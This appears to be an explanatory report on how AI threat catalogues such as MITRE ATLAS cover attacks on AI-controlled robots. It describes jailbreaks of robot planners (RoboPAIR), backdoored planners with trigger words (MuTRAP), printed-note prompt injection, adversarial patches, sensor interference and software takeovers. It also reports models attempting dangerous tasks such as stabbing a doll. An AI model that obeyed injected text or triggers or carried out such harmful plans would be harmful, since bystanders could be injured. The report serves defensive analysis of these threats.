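# How Threat Catalogues for AI Systems Cover Adversarial Attacks, Including Attacks on Robots

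## What threat catalogues are and how their coverage can be judged

A threat catalogue is a published, maintained list of attacks or threats in which each entry has a name and usually an identifier. Security engineers have long kept such lists for ordinary computers and networks. Several bodies have drawn up similar lists for AI systems, because a program that has learned its behaviour from data can fail in ways that hand-written software cannot. An attacker can corrupt the data it learns from or give it an input chosen to cause an error. The catalogues give the people who build, test and regulate these systems shared names for these threats.

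AI systems now also control machines such as warehouse carts, delivery robots and cars. An attack on one of these starts in the robot's surroundings or on its network, usually passes through a learned model, and ends with a heavy machine moving where it should not. A catalogue may cover that whole path or only the part involving the model. The difference is important to anyone who has to secure a robot.

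### The basic terms, on one example

A self-driving warehouse cart that reads signs through a camera might mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and drive on where people cross the aisle.

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The cart's weakness is that a few marks on the sign can make its vision model misread it. Arguably, the cart has a second weakness, because nothing else on board checks the reading.

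Threat is a much broader term. NIST's entry for *threat* lists about twenty definitions from its own publications, nearly all of which describe a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm. Most add that the harm comes through an information system, for example by unauthorised access or altered information. Only one, from NIST's guide to securing industrial equipment, mentions safety by name. None of them requires an attacker. A dismissed worker with a sheet of stickers is a threat to the cart, and under the broadest definitions so is low sun on the sign. NIST's entry for *threat source* covers both an intent to exploit a weakness and a situation that may trigger it by accident.

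An attack technique needs somebody to carry it out. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) separates an attacker's short-term goals, called tactics, from the means of reaching them, called techniques. Sticking a computed pattern on a stop sign is a technique, and making the model misread the sign is the tactic it serves. If sunlight causes the same misreading, there is no tactic or technique.

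The adversary model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The dismissed worker wants to cause a collision and can walk down the aisle, but cannot touch the cart's software. If the attacker were instead an employee of the software supplier, the plausible attacks would be different, even though the cart and its weaknesses are the same. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual names for attackers with different levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between.

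NIST defines risk by the impact of a threat and the likelihood that the threat occurs. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) distinguishes a threat, which exists by itself, from a risk, which measures how probable and how bad the threat's consequences are. A risk category is a heading under which a framework groups such consequences, such as injury to bystanders. The cart's collision belongs under that heading whether stickers or sunlight caused it.

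Much of the disagreement between catalogues is about whether a threat requires an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, leave out failures that come from design flaws without any adversary. Their scheme therefore excludes the sunlight case, even though it fits NIST's own definition of a threat. Neither choice is a mistake, but readers comparing two catalogues need to know whether each one covers only failures caused by an attacker.

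### Four kinds of document

People use the word "framework" for nearly everything in this field. Separating four kinds of document is useful because each kind has different users.

A knowledge base of techniques records what attackers do. Most later ones are modelled on ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013 for exercises on part of its own network. In these exercises, one team imitated known intruders and another tried to catch them. MITRE released ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. According to Strom and colleagues, testers use it to plan mock attacks, defenders use it to find the parts of a network where they would miss an attack, and analysts use it to describe how a particular group of intruders works. Its entries are based mainly on real incidents and threat reports, with some drawn from published research by professional testers.

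A taxonomy sorts attacks into classes by stated criteria. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five criteria, which are the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They write for people who design, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems, and they want later standards and practice guides to start from the same vocabulary. A taxonomy is useful for checking whether two papers describe the same attack, but not for learning about recent intrusions.

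Ranked lists are short on purpose. The best known come from OWASP, a software security foundation whose top-ten lists rank the weaknesses developers should deal with first. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, credits OWASP's list for language models with highlighting weaknesses in the application around the model but faults it for ignoring other kinds of machine learning. The description is fair, but the complaint is slightly odd because a list of ten can't cover everything and still set priorities.

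A risk framework tells an organisation how to find and manage possible harms from any cause. Its readers are risk managers, auditors and lawyers. Huwyler describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as four functions (govern, map, measure, manage) with no prescribed method for carrying them out, and argues that a language barrier separates these readers from the engineers who work with attack lists. Huwyler also proposes a new taxonomy to address this, and so has a reason to overstate the barrier. Still, the two groups do start from different questions, since an engineer asks how a sticker fooled a robot's camera and a lawyer asks who must pay for the resulting injury.

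These four kinds overlap. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, MITRE calls ATT&CK a knowledge base and a taxonomy in the same sentence. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts sources by whether they focus on vulnerabilities, incidents or adversaries. This scheme gives more prominence to incident collections, which supply much of the evidence. The largest it discusses, the AI Incident Database, held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026 by one tracker's count. The database records what went wrong and who was harmed, but often contains very little about the technique.

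### Five ways to attack a learned model

Whatever their form, the catalogues keep returning to the same handful of attacks on the model itself.

Evasion means altering a model's input at the time of use, without changing the model itself, so that the model gives a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs, and altered images that sent autonomous vehicles into the oncoming lane.

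Poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. The attacker either inserts or changes training data so that the model learns a fault, or introduces the fault directly by tampering with the model's parameters.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that only a chosen trigger activates, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers plant most backdoors through poisoning, so many catalogues list them under that heading.

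Prompt injection exploits the way applications built on language models combine trusted instructions and untrusted material into one text. An attacker puts instructions in the untrusted material, and the model follows them instead of the operator's. If the attacker hides the instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, rather than sending them to the model directly, the attack is usually called indirect prompt injection.

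A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its makers trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user. Jailbreaks and prompt injections often contain similar text, but a prompt injection displaces somebody else's instructions rather than defeating the model's own restrictions.

### From sensor to motor

In a chatbot, text goes in and text comes out. The chain in an AI-driven robot is longer.

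A robot collects signals from cameras, microphones, laser scanners, and touch and position sensors. Perception software turns these signals into a description of the scene, such as where the shelves and people are. A planner, often a language model, takes that description and an instruction ("bring the blue crate to bay four") and produces a sequence of steps. A controller turns each step into motor commands many times a second, correcting them as position readings come back. Some newer robots replace the middle of this chain with a single vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and the instruction and outputs movements directly. This leaves fewer connections between components to attack, but also fewer points where a defender can check what the robot is about to do.

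The chain is also a loop, because each movement changes what the robot sees next. A cart that misreads a sign may read it correctly from closer up, or the error may take the cart somewhere its model's training data didn't cover. An attacker who wants a printed pattern to work in a real aisle has to allow for the changing view. Vassilev and colleagues describe the standard method, expectation over transformation, which computes the pattern for a range of viewing angles and similar changes, whereas a purely digital attack needs only one fixed image.

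A robot cart raises four problems that a chatbot's designers rarely have to consider. First, anyone nearby can reach its sensors. A roll of tape may be enough to change what the cart sees, whereas changing what a chatbot reads requires an account or control of a document that the chatbot will fetch. Second, there is less time to check an output before it takes effect. A chatbot's operator can hold back an answer for a second while another program checks it, but a cart travelling at two metres a second covers two metres in that time. Third, the cart may cause irreversible harm, such as a crushed hand, whereas a reader can ignore a bad answer. Fourth, the people in the way are often bystanders who never chose to use the system and may not know how to stop it.

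An attacker can bypass a robot's learned model altogether. Someone who breaks into the onboard computer, for example, can command the motors without fooling any camera. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform beneath an AI system to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This division is reasonable in principle, but it means that a robot's owner needs at least two catalogues and has to notice which attacks each one covers.

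### What makes a taxonomy good, and why none can be complete

The usual criteria come from outside security. In *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) looked at 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, and found that 30 did not identify the method behind their taxonomy. In response, the researchers proposed a formal definition of a taxonomy and a procedure for developing one.

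On their definition a taxonomy *T* is a set of *n* dimensions, each with at least two possible characteristics:

*T* = { *Dᵢ*, *i* = 1, …, *n* | *Dᵢ* = { *Cᵢⱼ*, *j* = 1, …, *kᵢ* ; *kᵢ* ≥ 2 } }

The characteristics within a dimension must be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that every object has exactly one of them. An attack, for example, would have one value for "stage of attack" and one for "attacker's knowledge".

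Some attacks do not fit into only one category. If "stage" has the values training and use, a backdoor belongs under both, because the attacker corrupts the training data and later has to show the model the trigger. ATT&CK is not designed to have mutually exclusive categories. Strom and colleagues give the example of an intruder's web traffic on an unusual port, which analysts should record under two techniques because each points a defender to different evidence. This overlap is a defect by the strict definition, but it is more helpful to the people who use ATT&CK.

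Nickerson and colleagues require a useful taxonomy to have five qualities beyond meeting the formal definition. It must be concise enough to keep in mind and robust, meaning it has enough dimensions to distinguish its objects. They admit that these two qualities are in tension. It must also be comprehensive, extendible when new kinds of object appear, and explanatory, so that readers can learn about an object's nature from its place in the taxonomy. These qualities are necessary for a taxonomy to be useful. The only sufficient condition they offer is that others use it, which they concede is circular.

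Under one of their two readings of "comprehensive", a taxonomy must be able to classify all *known* objects in its domain. Huwyler sorted 133 cases from the AI Incident Database into nine domains, and every case fitted. This is weaker evidence of coverage than it seems, because 81 of the cases went under "misuse", a heading wide enough to include deepfakes, disinformation and prompt injection. Few cases will fall outside a scheme that has a few very wide headings. The preprint also gives two different periods for the sample, 2019 to 2025 in one passage and May to November 2025 in another. Even with a sound sample, the test could only show that the scheme covers attacks and other incidents that had already been reported.

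No one can prove that a threat catalogue is exhaustive, because that would require showing that no attack outside it is possible, and attackers can always invent new ones. A single new technique that doesn't fit the catalogue would disprove the claim, however many known attacks do fit. The record of existing attacks is also incomplete. Strom and colleagues note that victims never make most incidents public. Vassilev and colleagues, who counted more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, explicitly do not claim completeness.

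It makes sense to judge a threat catalogue's coverage by how specifically it describes attacks that researchers have already shown to be possible. A catalogue can include every attack, even future ones, only if its categories cover all the logical possibilities. For example, every attack affects a model before deployment, after deployment, or both. A catch-all category called "other" also makes a catalogue exhaustive. But these categories are so broad that testers learn almost nothing from them about what to try.

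### The 18-cell test

The test for the catalogues uses six attacks on robots: a jailbroken planner, a backdoored planner, a printed instruction, an adversarial patch, sensor interference and a software takeover. Each attack has three steps (the way in, the manipulation of the learned model, and the physical result), so there are 18 cells in total.

This report grades the steps of an attack separately because catalogues tend to put them in different categories. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the scheme of the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer-run collection, which lists "adversarial example" under security and "physical safety" under performance. The cart that ran the stop sign belongs in both categories, and a single grade for the whole attack would not show that.

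Each cell gets one of three grades: *named* if an entry describes this attack step on a physical system, *general* if only a broader entry fits, and *absent* if no entry fits. The whole text of an entry counts, including its examples, so an entry on evasion that discusses altered road signs in front of a car can count as *named* even if its title doesn't mention a machine.

An invented example shows how the grading works. Weeding robots on vegetable farms use a vision model to tell weeds from seedlings. Their maker retrains the model each month on photographs that farmers upload to a shared collection. A saboteur uploads several thousand pictures of young carrots labelled as weeds, and after the next update the robots pull up carrots. Suppose a catalogue has one entry on tampering with shared data collections, which uses farm machinery as its example, and another on training-data poisoning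 in general terms. The catalogue's section on consequences lists only stolen data and interrupted service.

| Step | What happens | Closest entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | False photographs enter the shared collection | Tampering with shared data, with a farm-machine example | Named |
| Manipulation of the model | The model learns that carrots are weeds | Training-data poisoning, no machine mentioned | General |
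| Physical result | Robots destroy the crop | None: only stolen data and interrupted service | Absent |

Another grader could argue that a robot that pulls up carrots is not weeding properly, so "interrupted service" fits and the last cell should be "general". The table doesn't use that grade because the robots ran all day without interruption. Some of the 18 cells will be as arguable as this one, so a difference of one or two cells between catalogues means little.

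This report devised the test to compare documents written for different purposes, and no standards body has endorsed it. It treats all 18 cells as equally important, although they are not for any particular robot. A high count also doesn't show that a catalogue is useful. Someone could match every cell with 18 one-line entries that help no one, while a ranked list that leaves most cells empty may still help a developer decide what to fix first. Strom and colleagues warn users of ATT&CK against a similar mistake. They did not write it as a checklist, and they think it unrealistic for any organisation to cover every technique. A technique that a defender has marked as covered may still work when an intruder carries it out with a different tool.

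## Six attacks on AI-driven robots

The six attacks in the 18-cell test all come from published work, but some were tested more realistically than others. Some researchers only asked a model for a plan or ran the plan in a simulator. Others moved a robot in a laboratory, with toys standing in for people. A few attacked a robot that anyone can buy. The table breaks each attack into the three steps that a catalogue would have to describe.

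| Attack | Way in | Manipulation of the model | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken planner | The user's own instructions, typed or spoken | The planner drops its refusal and writes a harmful plan | The robot carries out the plan, for example by running into a person |
| Backdoored planner | Corrupted training by a supplier | A trigger in the instruction switches the planner to a harmful plan | The robot injures someone during an ordinary task |
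| Printed instruction | A note or sign in the camera's view | The planner follows the text instead of its operator | The robot moves the wrong object or drives to the wrong place |
| Adversarial patch | A computed pattern in the camera's view | The VLA outputs the wrong movements | The arm misses, hits something or freezes |
| Sensor interference | Sound, light or radio waves aimed at a sensor | The model works from a false reading | The robot reacts to something that isn't there |
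| Software takeover | A flaw in the robot's ordinary software | None needed, because the intruder overrides the model | The intruder drives the robot |

The last two attacks don't fit the middle step well. During sensor interference, the model may work perfectly and still choose badly, and a software takeover doesn't involve the model. For these two cells, the test is whether a catalogue has an entry on false readings reaching a model, or on an intruder overriding a model's commands.

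### Jailbroken planner

RoboPAIR automatically searches for jailbreaks against robots. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, adapted it from PAIR, a method for attacking chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and another model scores the answer from one to ten. The attacking model then uses the score to try to improve the prompt. PAIR worked poorly on robots because its prompts were often requests for information instead of movement, or for functions the robot didn't have. The researchers gave the attacking model a list of the robot's real functions and added a fourth model to check that the robot could run the resulting code. Each search lasted at most ten rounds.

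The researchers tried RoboPAIR on three targets. Dolphins, a driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, is open, so an attacker can inspect all of it (white-box access). The Jackal, a small wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The attacker knew the design but couldn't access the conventional software that steers the robot (gray-box). The Unitree Go2 is a robot dog on general sale, and the attacker could only talk to it (black-box). For each target, the researchers chose seven harmful actions, such as hitting a pedestrian or blocking an emergency exit, and tried to elicit each one five times.

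| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Asking again with less detail | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| A fixed, hand-written template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Dolphins only wrote driving plans for short video clips, and no car carried them out. The Go2 result is better evidence because the researchers counted a success only when the dog physically carried out the action. They also got it to switch off its own obstacle avoidance. The danger was still staged, since in the bomb-delivery task the dog carried no bomb and only walked forward a metre and sat down.

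That example also explains why asking again with less detail worked almost as well as RoboPAIR. A chatbot can recognise bomb-making instructions from the text alone, but a planner can't tell from "walk forward" whether somebody is in the way. Robey and colleagues conclude that robots of this kind lack protection even against thinly disguised requests, and they ask whether automated jailbreaks are necessary.

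The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) is more reassuring about RoboPAIR and similar methods, arguing that they need a lot of computation and significant access to the target. That argument seems too strong for RoboPAIR. Its first attempt on Dolphins usually succeeded, and the researchers had only voice access to the Go2 robot dog. They did learn the dog's hidden operating instructions before the attack, but they got them by asking the dog.

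By 2026, testers had found that much newer models often didn't need a jailbreak. RoboCurve, an American company that evaluates robots, published a test called RoboHarm in September 2026. It gave three models control of a pair of real robot arms and simply asked them to do dangerous things, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster or pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials, not counting a task that involved stabbing a baby doll. Claude refused the doll task all 20 times, while Astra never refused it on safety grounds.

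Claude completed 34 of its 80 attempts and Astra 60 of 97. MolmoAct2, a robot model from the research institute Ai2, completed only 6 of 71. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that MolmoAct2 can't refuse in words, and that RoboCurve used only one wording per task, in five scenes. The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the results don't show which of these made Claude refuse.

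RoboHarm creates a problem for any catalogue that covers harmful instructions only under "jailbreak". A jailbreak is a way to get past a refusal, so the entry doesn't quite describe cases where the planner doesn't refuse and a malicious user needs no technique.

### Backdoored planner

In a backdoor attack, the instruction can look almost ordinary because the attacker has already tampered with the system. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a Binghamton University paper accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, demonstrates such an attack on a common setup for robot planners. A large general-purpose language model runs on a server, and each robot carries a small set of trained numbers, called a soft prompt, that adapts the model to a job such as kitchen work. The attack corrupts the soft prompt and leaves the large model unchanged.

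The attacker needs to supply the training data for the soft prompt or run the training, but doesn't need access to the robot's hardware. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that this is a realistic assumption because many robotics companies use models that a third party has trained for them. The trigger must also appear in an instruction once the robot is working, so the attacker has to be able to give the robot orders or trick the owner into including an odd word.

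The researchers trained the soft prompt on sensible plans for ordinary requests and, at the same time, on harmful plans for requests containing a trigger. On seven open models of at most eight billion parameters, the attack scored between 97.3% and 100%. The score gives partial credit, though. The harmful plan had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), and a plan with only the first two still earned two thirds of a point. At 97.3%, as many as 8% of the plans could have left out the cut.

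MuTRAP's main technical novelty is planting several triggers, so that an attacker can switch to another if the owner notices one. But when the researchers planted ten triggers chosen by hand, the model learned to treat unfamiliar words as triggers and misbehaved on 71.6% of random words. Triggers chosen by optimisation reduced this to 2.5%.

A backdoor is only useful to an attacker if it stays hidden. Without a trigger, the plans almost never included harmful steps. Average success on six simulated household tasks was also about the same with and without the backdoor, which Al Nahian and colleagues take as evidence of stealth. But success on some individual tasks changed a lot. One model's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A careful buyer who could compare the model with a clean version might notice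 that something was wrong.

All of these numbers come from written plans or a simulator. The physical demonstration used an industrial arm on a wheeled Segway base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. The paper describes a request to serve an apple, with an invented word as the trigger. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes a version with a two-letter trigger. In that version, the robot fetches the apple and the knife as asked, and only the last step of the plan changes, from cutting the apple to cutting the hand. The demonstration shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan, but it gives no success rate.

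### Printed instruction

An attacker who can't talk to the robot, train its model or access its software may still be able to leave a note where its camera will see it. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this form of prompt injection on three models that accept both images and text. Each model received an overhead photograph of a table with coloured baskets and plastic food, plus an instruction that required it to put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note lay below the baskets.

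No robot moved in the experiment, although Arab48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026) describes it as one with a camera-equipped robot arm. The researchers photographed the table beneath a real arm, sent the photographs to the models and read the plans the models returned. The paper opens with a drawing of a note on a coffee cup that makes an arm swing out near a person, but the experiments measured only whether food would go into the wrong basket.

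The researchers ran 5,670 trials. They tested each model with 20 attack notes and one harmless note, across three table layouts and three wordings of the instruction, and repeated each combination ten times. The repeats used the same photograph, and the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the study is closer to 567 separate tests.

The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused an error. Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked, but notes presented as coming from an operator, a safety system or the robot's own controls succeeded 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the instruction.

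Gemini's overall failure rate rose from 21.3% with the simplest instruction to 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite.

The models read the note correctly and followed it. Their stated reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of the 1,105 successful attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's better result to inattention, and write that Qwen complied every time its reasoning mentioned the note. But they also report that Qwen's reasoning mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

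Simple defences helped a lot. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75% to 100%, depending on the model. Having the same model check the plan in a separate query cut them by 85% to 100%. Blanking out all text before the model saw the photograph stopped every attack, but a robot that has to read medicine labels can't use this defence.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested deceptive signs on a moving machine. They used a computer search to choose each sign's wording, which requires an attacker who can query the model many times. Their four targets were a drone making an emergency landing, a self-driving system, an aerial tracking system and a real robotic vehicle. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), the vehicle was a small robotic car inside a university building, and the attacks worked in both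 good and bad lighting. The team still planned to test them in conditions such as heavy rain.

### Adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker computes to push a model towards a wrong output, which for a VLA is a wrong movement. The pattern needs no words and means nothing to a person.

In its simplest, purely digital form, evasion means finding a small change *δ* to a camera image *x* that solves this problem:

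minimise *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*, *u*), *a′* ) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the model, *u* is the operator's instruction and *a′* is the movement the attacker wants. *L* measures how far the model's output is from that movement, and *ε* limits the change so that a person won't notice it.

For a printed patch *p*, the attacker uses expectation over transformation and minimises an average:

minimise E[ *L*( *f*( *A*(*p*, *x*, *t*), *u* ), *a′* ) ]

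*A* applies a transformation *t* to the patch, such as rotation, resizing or a change in lighting, and then places it in the image. E averages over many images and transformations. The limit *ε* no longer applies, because the patch can look as strange as the attacker likes, but its size and position are constrained.

The view from a camera on a robot arm can change a great deal. If a wrist camera moves from one metre to 20 centimetres away from a patch, the patch becomes five times as wide in the image. The viewing angle also changes, and the gripper may cover part of the pattern. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists viewing angle, distance, obstruction, lighting and the robot's own motion among the conditions that a physical attack must survive.

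The changing view can also help the attacker because, as Liu and colleagues point out, small errors can grow over a long movement. A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose the patch adds an error *d* at every step and the robot carries over a fraction *g* of its existing error:

*eₖ₊₁* = *g* · *eₖ* + *d*

If *d* is one millimetre and *g* is 1, the arm is five centimetres off after 50 steps. If *g* is 1.05, because each error moves the arm into a position the robot handles slightly worse, the arm is about 21 centimetres off. But if the robot corrects a fifth of its error at each step, so that *g* is 0.8, the error never exceeds five millimetres. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why testing a patch on single images is a poor way to predict what the arm will do.

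Errors can build up inside the model as well. *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations* (Pan et al., 2026) studies robot models that refine random noise into a movement over several internal steps. Each step affects the next, so a disturbance can spread before the arm moves.

An attacker can freeze a robot by using the same formula with *a′* set to no movement. Liu and colleagues list freezing as a possible result of attacks on robot models. Stopping can be dangerous, for example when a cart stops in a fire exit or an arm stops while holding something over a flame. A monitor that checks only for dangerous movements would miss this attack.

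Tests in simulators and on stored images don't establish whether a patch works on a physical arm. Al Nahian and colleagues compare MuTRAP with three earlier studies of adversarial inputs to robot planners and VLAs, and report that only one of the three included an attack on a real robot.

### RoboCurve's test of altered images

RoboCurve did test altered images on real arms in RoboSpoof, a study it published in November 2026. The researchers changed the images after the cameras had taken them rather than using a patch, so an attacker would need access to the connection between camera and model. They tested two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, all of them general-purpose models rather than VLAs.

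Each model controlled two robot arms and received images from three low-resolution cameras. According to Arab48, the researchers tested five dangerous tasks, including stabbing a doll and pouring water into a toaster. They ran each task with the original images, with images blurred to imitate a dirty lens, and with images that an AI tool had edited to hide the danger. In the edited images, the doll became an apple and the toaster became a pot.

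ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the counts behind the reported percentages.

| Images | Attempts at the dangerous task | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Edited | 291 of 300 | 97% |

The totals match the design, since five models, five tasks and 12 repeats make 300 trials for each type of image. The company announced the results just before presenting them in a conference session for late-breaking work, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

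The most quotable figure, 97%, is probably also the least informative, because a model that sees an apple and is ordered to stab it has no reason to refuse. Blurring is more worrying. It only removed information, yet the models mostly carried on instead of stopping to ask what the object was. A greasy lens could have the same effect without an attacker.

The 27% for original images is puzzling because two models in RoboHarm attempted nearly everything outside the doll task. The two tests used different sets of models and tasks. Arab48 also reports that the RoboSpoof models had instructions not to carry out harmful tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Small changes in the set-up seem to greatly affect how often these models refuse, and neither percentage is a reliable estimate for robots in general.

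### Sensor interference

Sensor interference makes the sensor itself report something false, whereas a camera shown a patch still takes an accurate picture of a strange object. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains sensor interference through the difference between what a sensor should respond to and what it actually responds to. A microphone should pick up sound between 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, but its parts also react to ultrasound and laser light.

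They divide the weaknesses into two types. In an *out-of-range* attack, the signal is the kind the sensor is meant to measure, but it is too strong or at the wrong frequency. A very bright light, for example, can drive an optical sensor to its maximum reading. In a *cross-field* attack, the signal is a different physical kind. Sound at the right pitch can shake the tiny moving parts of a gyroscope, which registers a rotation that never happened. Radio waves can enter through a wire that acts as an antenna.

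One out-of-range effect, called aliasing, shows how a signal can get past a sensor's electronics. A digital sensor measures at fixed intervals. If it takes *ωₛ* readings a second and receives a signal of frequency *ω* that is too fast for it, it records a slower one:

*ωₐ* = | *ω* − *k* · *ωₛ* |

where *k* is the whole number nearest to *ω*/*ωₛ*. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second and receives a vibration of 1,003 hertz therefore records a gentle sway of 3 hertz. For a robot that balances on two legs, this is a believable reading, and the robot may lean to correct it.

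The attacker usually doesn't have to touch the robot. Most of the research assumes that the attacker can study an identical device beforehand and then use ordinary equipment such as speakers, lasers, antennas and signal generators. The attacker may drown out the real measurement or replace it with a plausible false one, and either can directly change what the robot does. The attacker may also spy on signals that leak from the sensor, which doesn't directly affect the robot's behavior.

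The evidence covers sensors in many kinds of machine rather than one particular robot. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated many of these attacks in laboratories, and that some studies question how practical they are elsewhere. They also mention factory explosions, aircraft crashes and deaths involving industrial robots that followed incorrect readings. These accidents show that false readings can lead to deaths, but not that an attacker caused any of them.

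Engineers often suggest defending a robot by combining several sensors or relying on its constant corrections. Xiao and colleagues found that neither of these, nor learned perception, fully protects against this kind of attack. They also leave adversarial patches out of their survey because a patch doesn't exploit the sensor. The same distinction separates the two attacks in the 18-cell test.

### Software takeover

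In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw called UniPwn in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. ZME Science's *Cybersecurity Experts Say These Humanoid Robots Secretly Send Data to China* reports that the flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. An attacker within wireless range could take full control of the robot's computer. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, said that an infected robot could then find and infect other Unitree robots nearby without further help.

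The Go2 is also the robot dog that Robey and colleagues jailbroke with RoboPAIR. RoboPAIR needed carefully chosen words to get past the dog's refusals, but an intruder who uses the Bluetooth flaw doesn't encounter those refusals. A language model that refused every harmful request would therefore have stopped RoboPAIR but not UniPwn.

An earlier Unitree robot dog, the Go1, had a different flaw. ZME Science's *These Robot Dogs Kept Going Viral on Social Media* reports that Makris and a colleague, Kevin Finisterre, found an undocumented remote-access service on it. Whenever a Go1 was online, the service connected it to an outside company's network, through which a stranger could watch the camera feed and move the robot. The researchers counted 1,919 Go1s that had connected, some at universities such as MIT and Princeton. Unitree said its newer models did not have this problem.

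These accounts show that strangers could have controlled robots on general sale, but they don't describe anyone being hurt. Telegraph.bg's *ТАЙНА АРМИЯ* makes a more dramatic claim, that the security group DARKNAVY took over a $14,200 humanoid robot at a convention in Shanghai and made it knock a mannequin to the ground. The article retells a *Daily Mail* story, so it is weak evidence for the details.

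### Attacks outside research

Apart from the sensor survey, which covers many kinds of device, only the jailbreak and the software takeovers involved a complete, commercially available robot. The backdoor, the deceptive road signs and both RoboCurve tests involved real machines that researchers had assembled for the purpose. The printed notes in Samarakoon and colleagues' study did not make any robot move.

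Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who meant no harm. The clearest claim of a malicious intrusion comes from Unitree, which responded to the Go1 findings by saying that hackers had illegally obtained a management key and used it to change data and programs on users' machines. It isn't clear whether Unitree meant criminals or the researchers who exposed the flaw, and ZME Science leaves open whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

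The shortage of confirmed attacks on robots is only slightly reassuring, because victims often keep intrusions private, and someone whose robot suddenly hits a shelf may assume that it malfunctioned. Published research doesn't show how common attacks are either, since researchers choose attacks that are interesting or convenient to study. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers on an attack reflects how much attention it gets, not how likely it is. A catalogue that relied mainly on confirmed incidents, as ATT&CK does, would therefore contain very little about robots. One that accepted research demonstrations would have to decide whether a plan that no robot ever carried out is enough evidence to include an attack.

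## MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Its layout follows that of ATT&CK. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, the project began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a collaboration with Microsoft and others, and took its current name in 2021.

ATLAS covers most of the steps an attacker would take to attack a robot's learned model, including the use of printed stickers and laser pointers, but it contains almost nothing about what the robot does after the attack.

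### What the data file contains

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a machine-readable data file. Release 2026.07 contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations (defensive measures) (MITRE, 2026).

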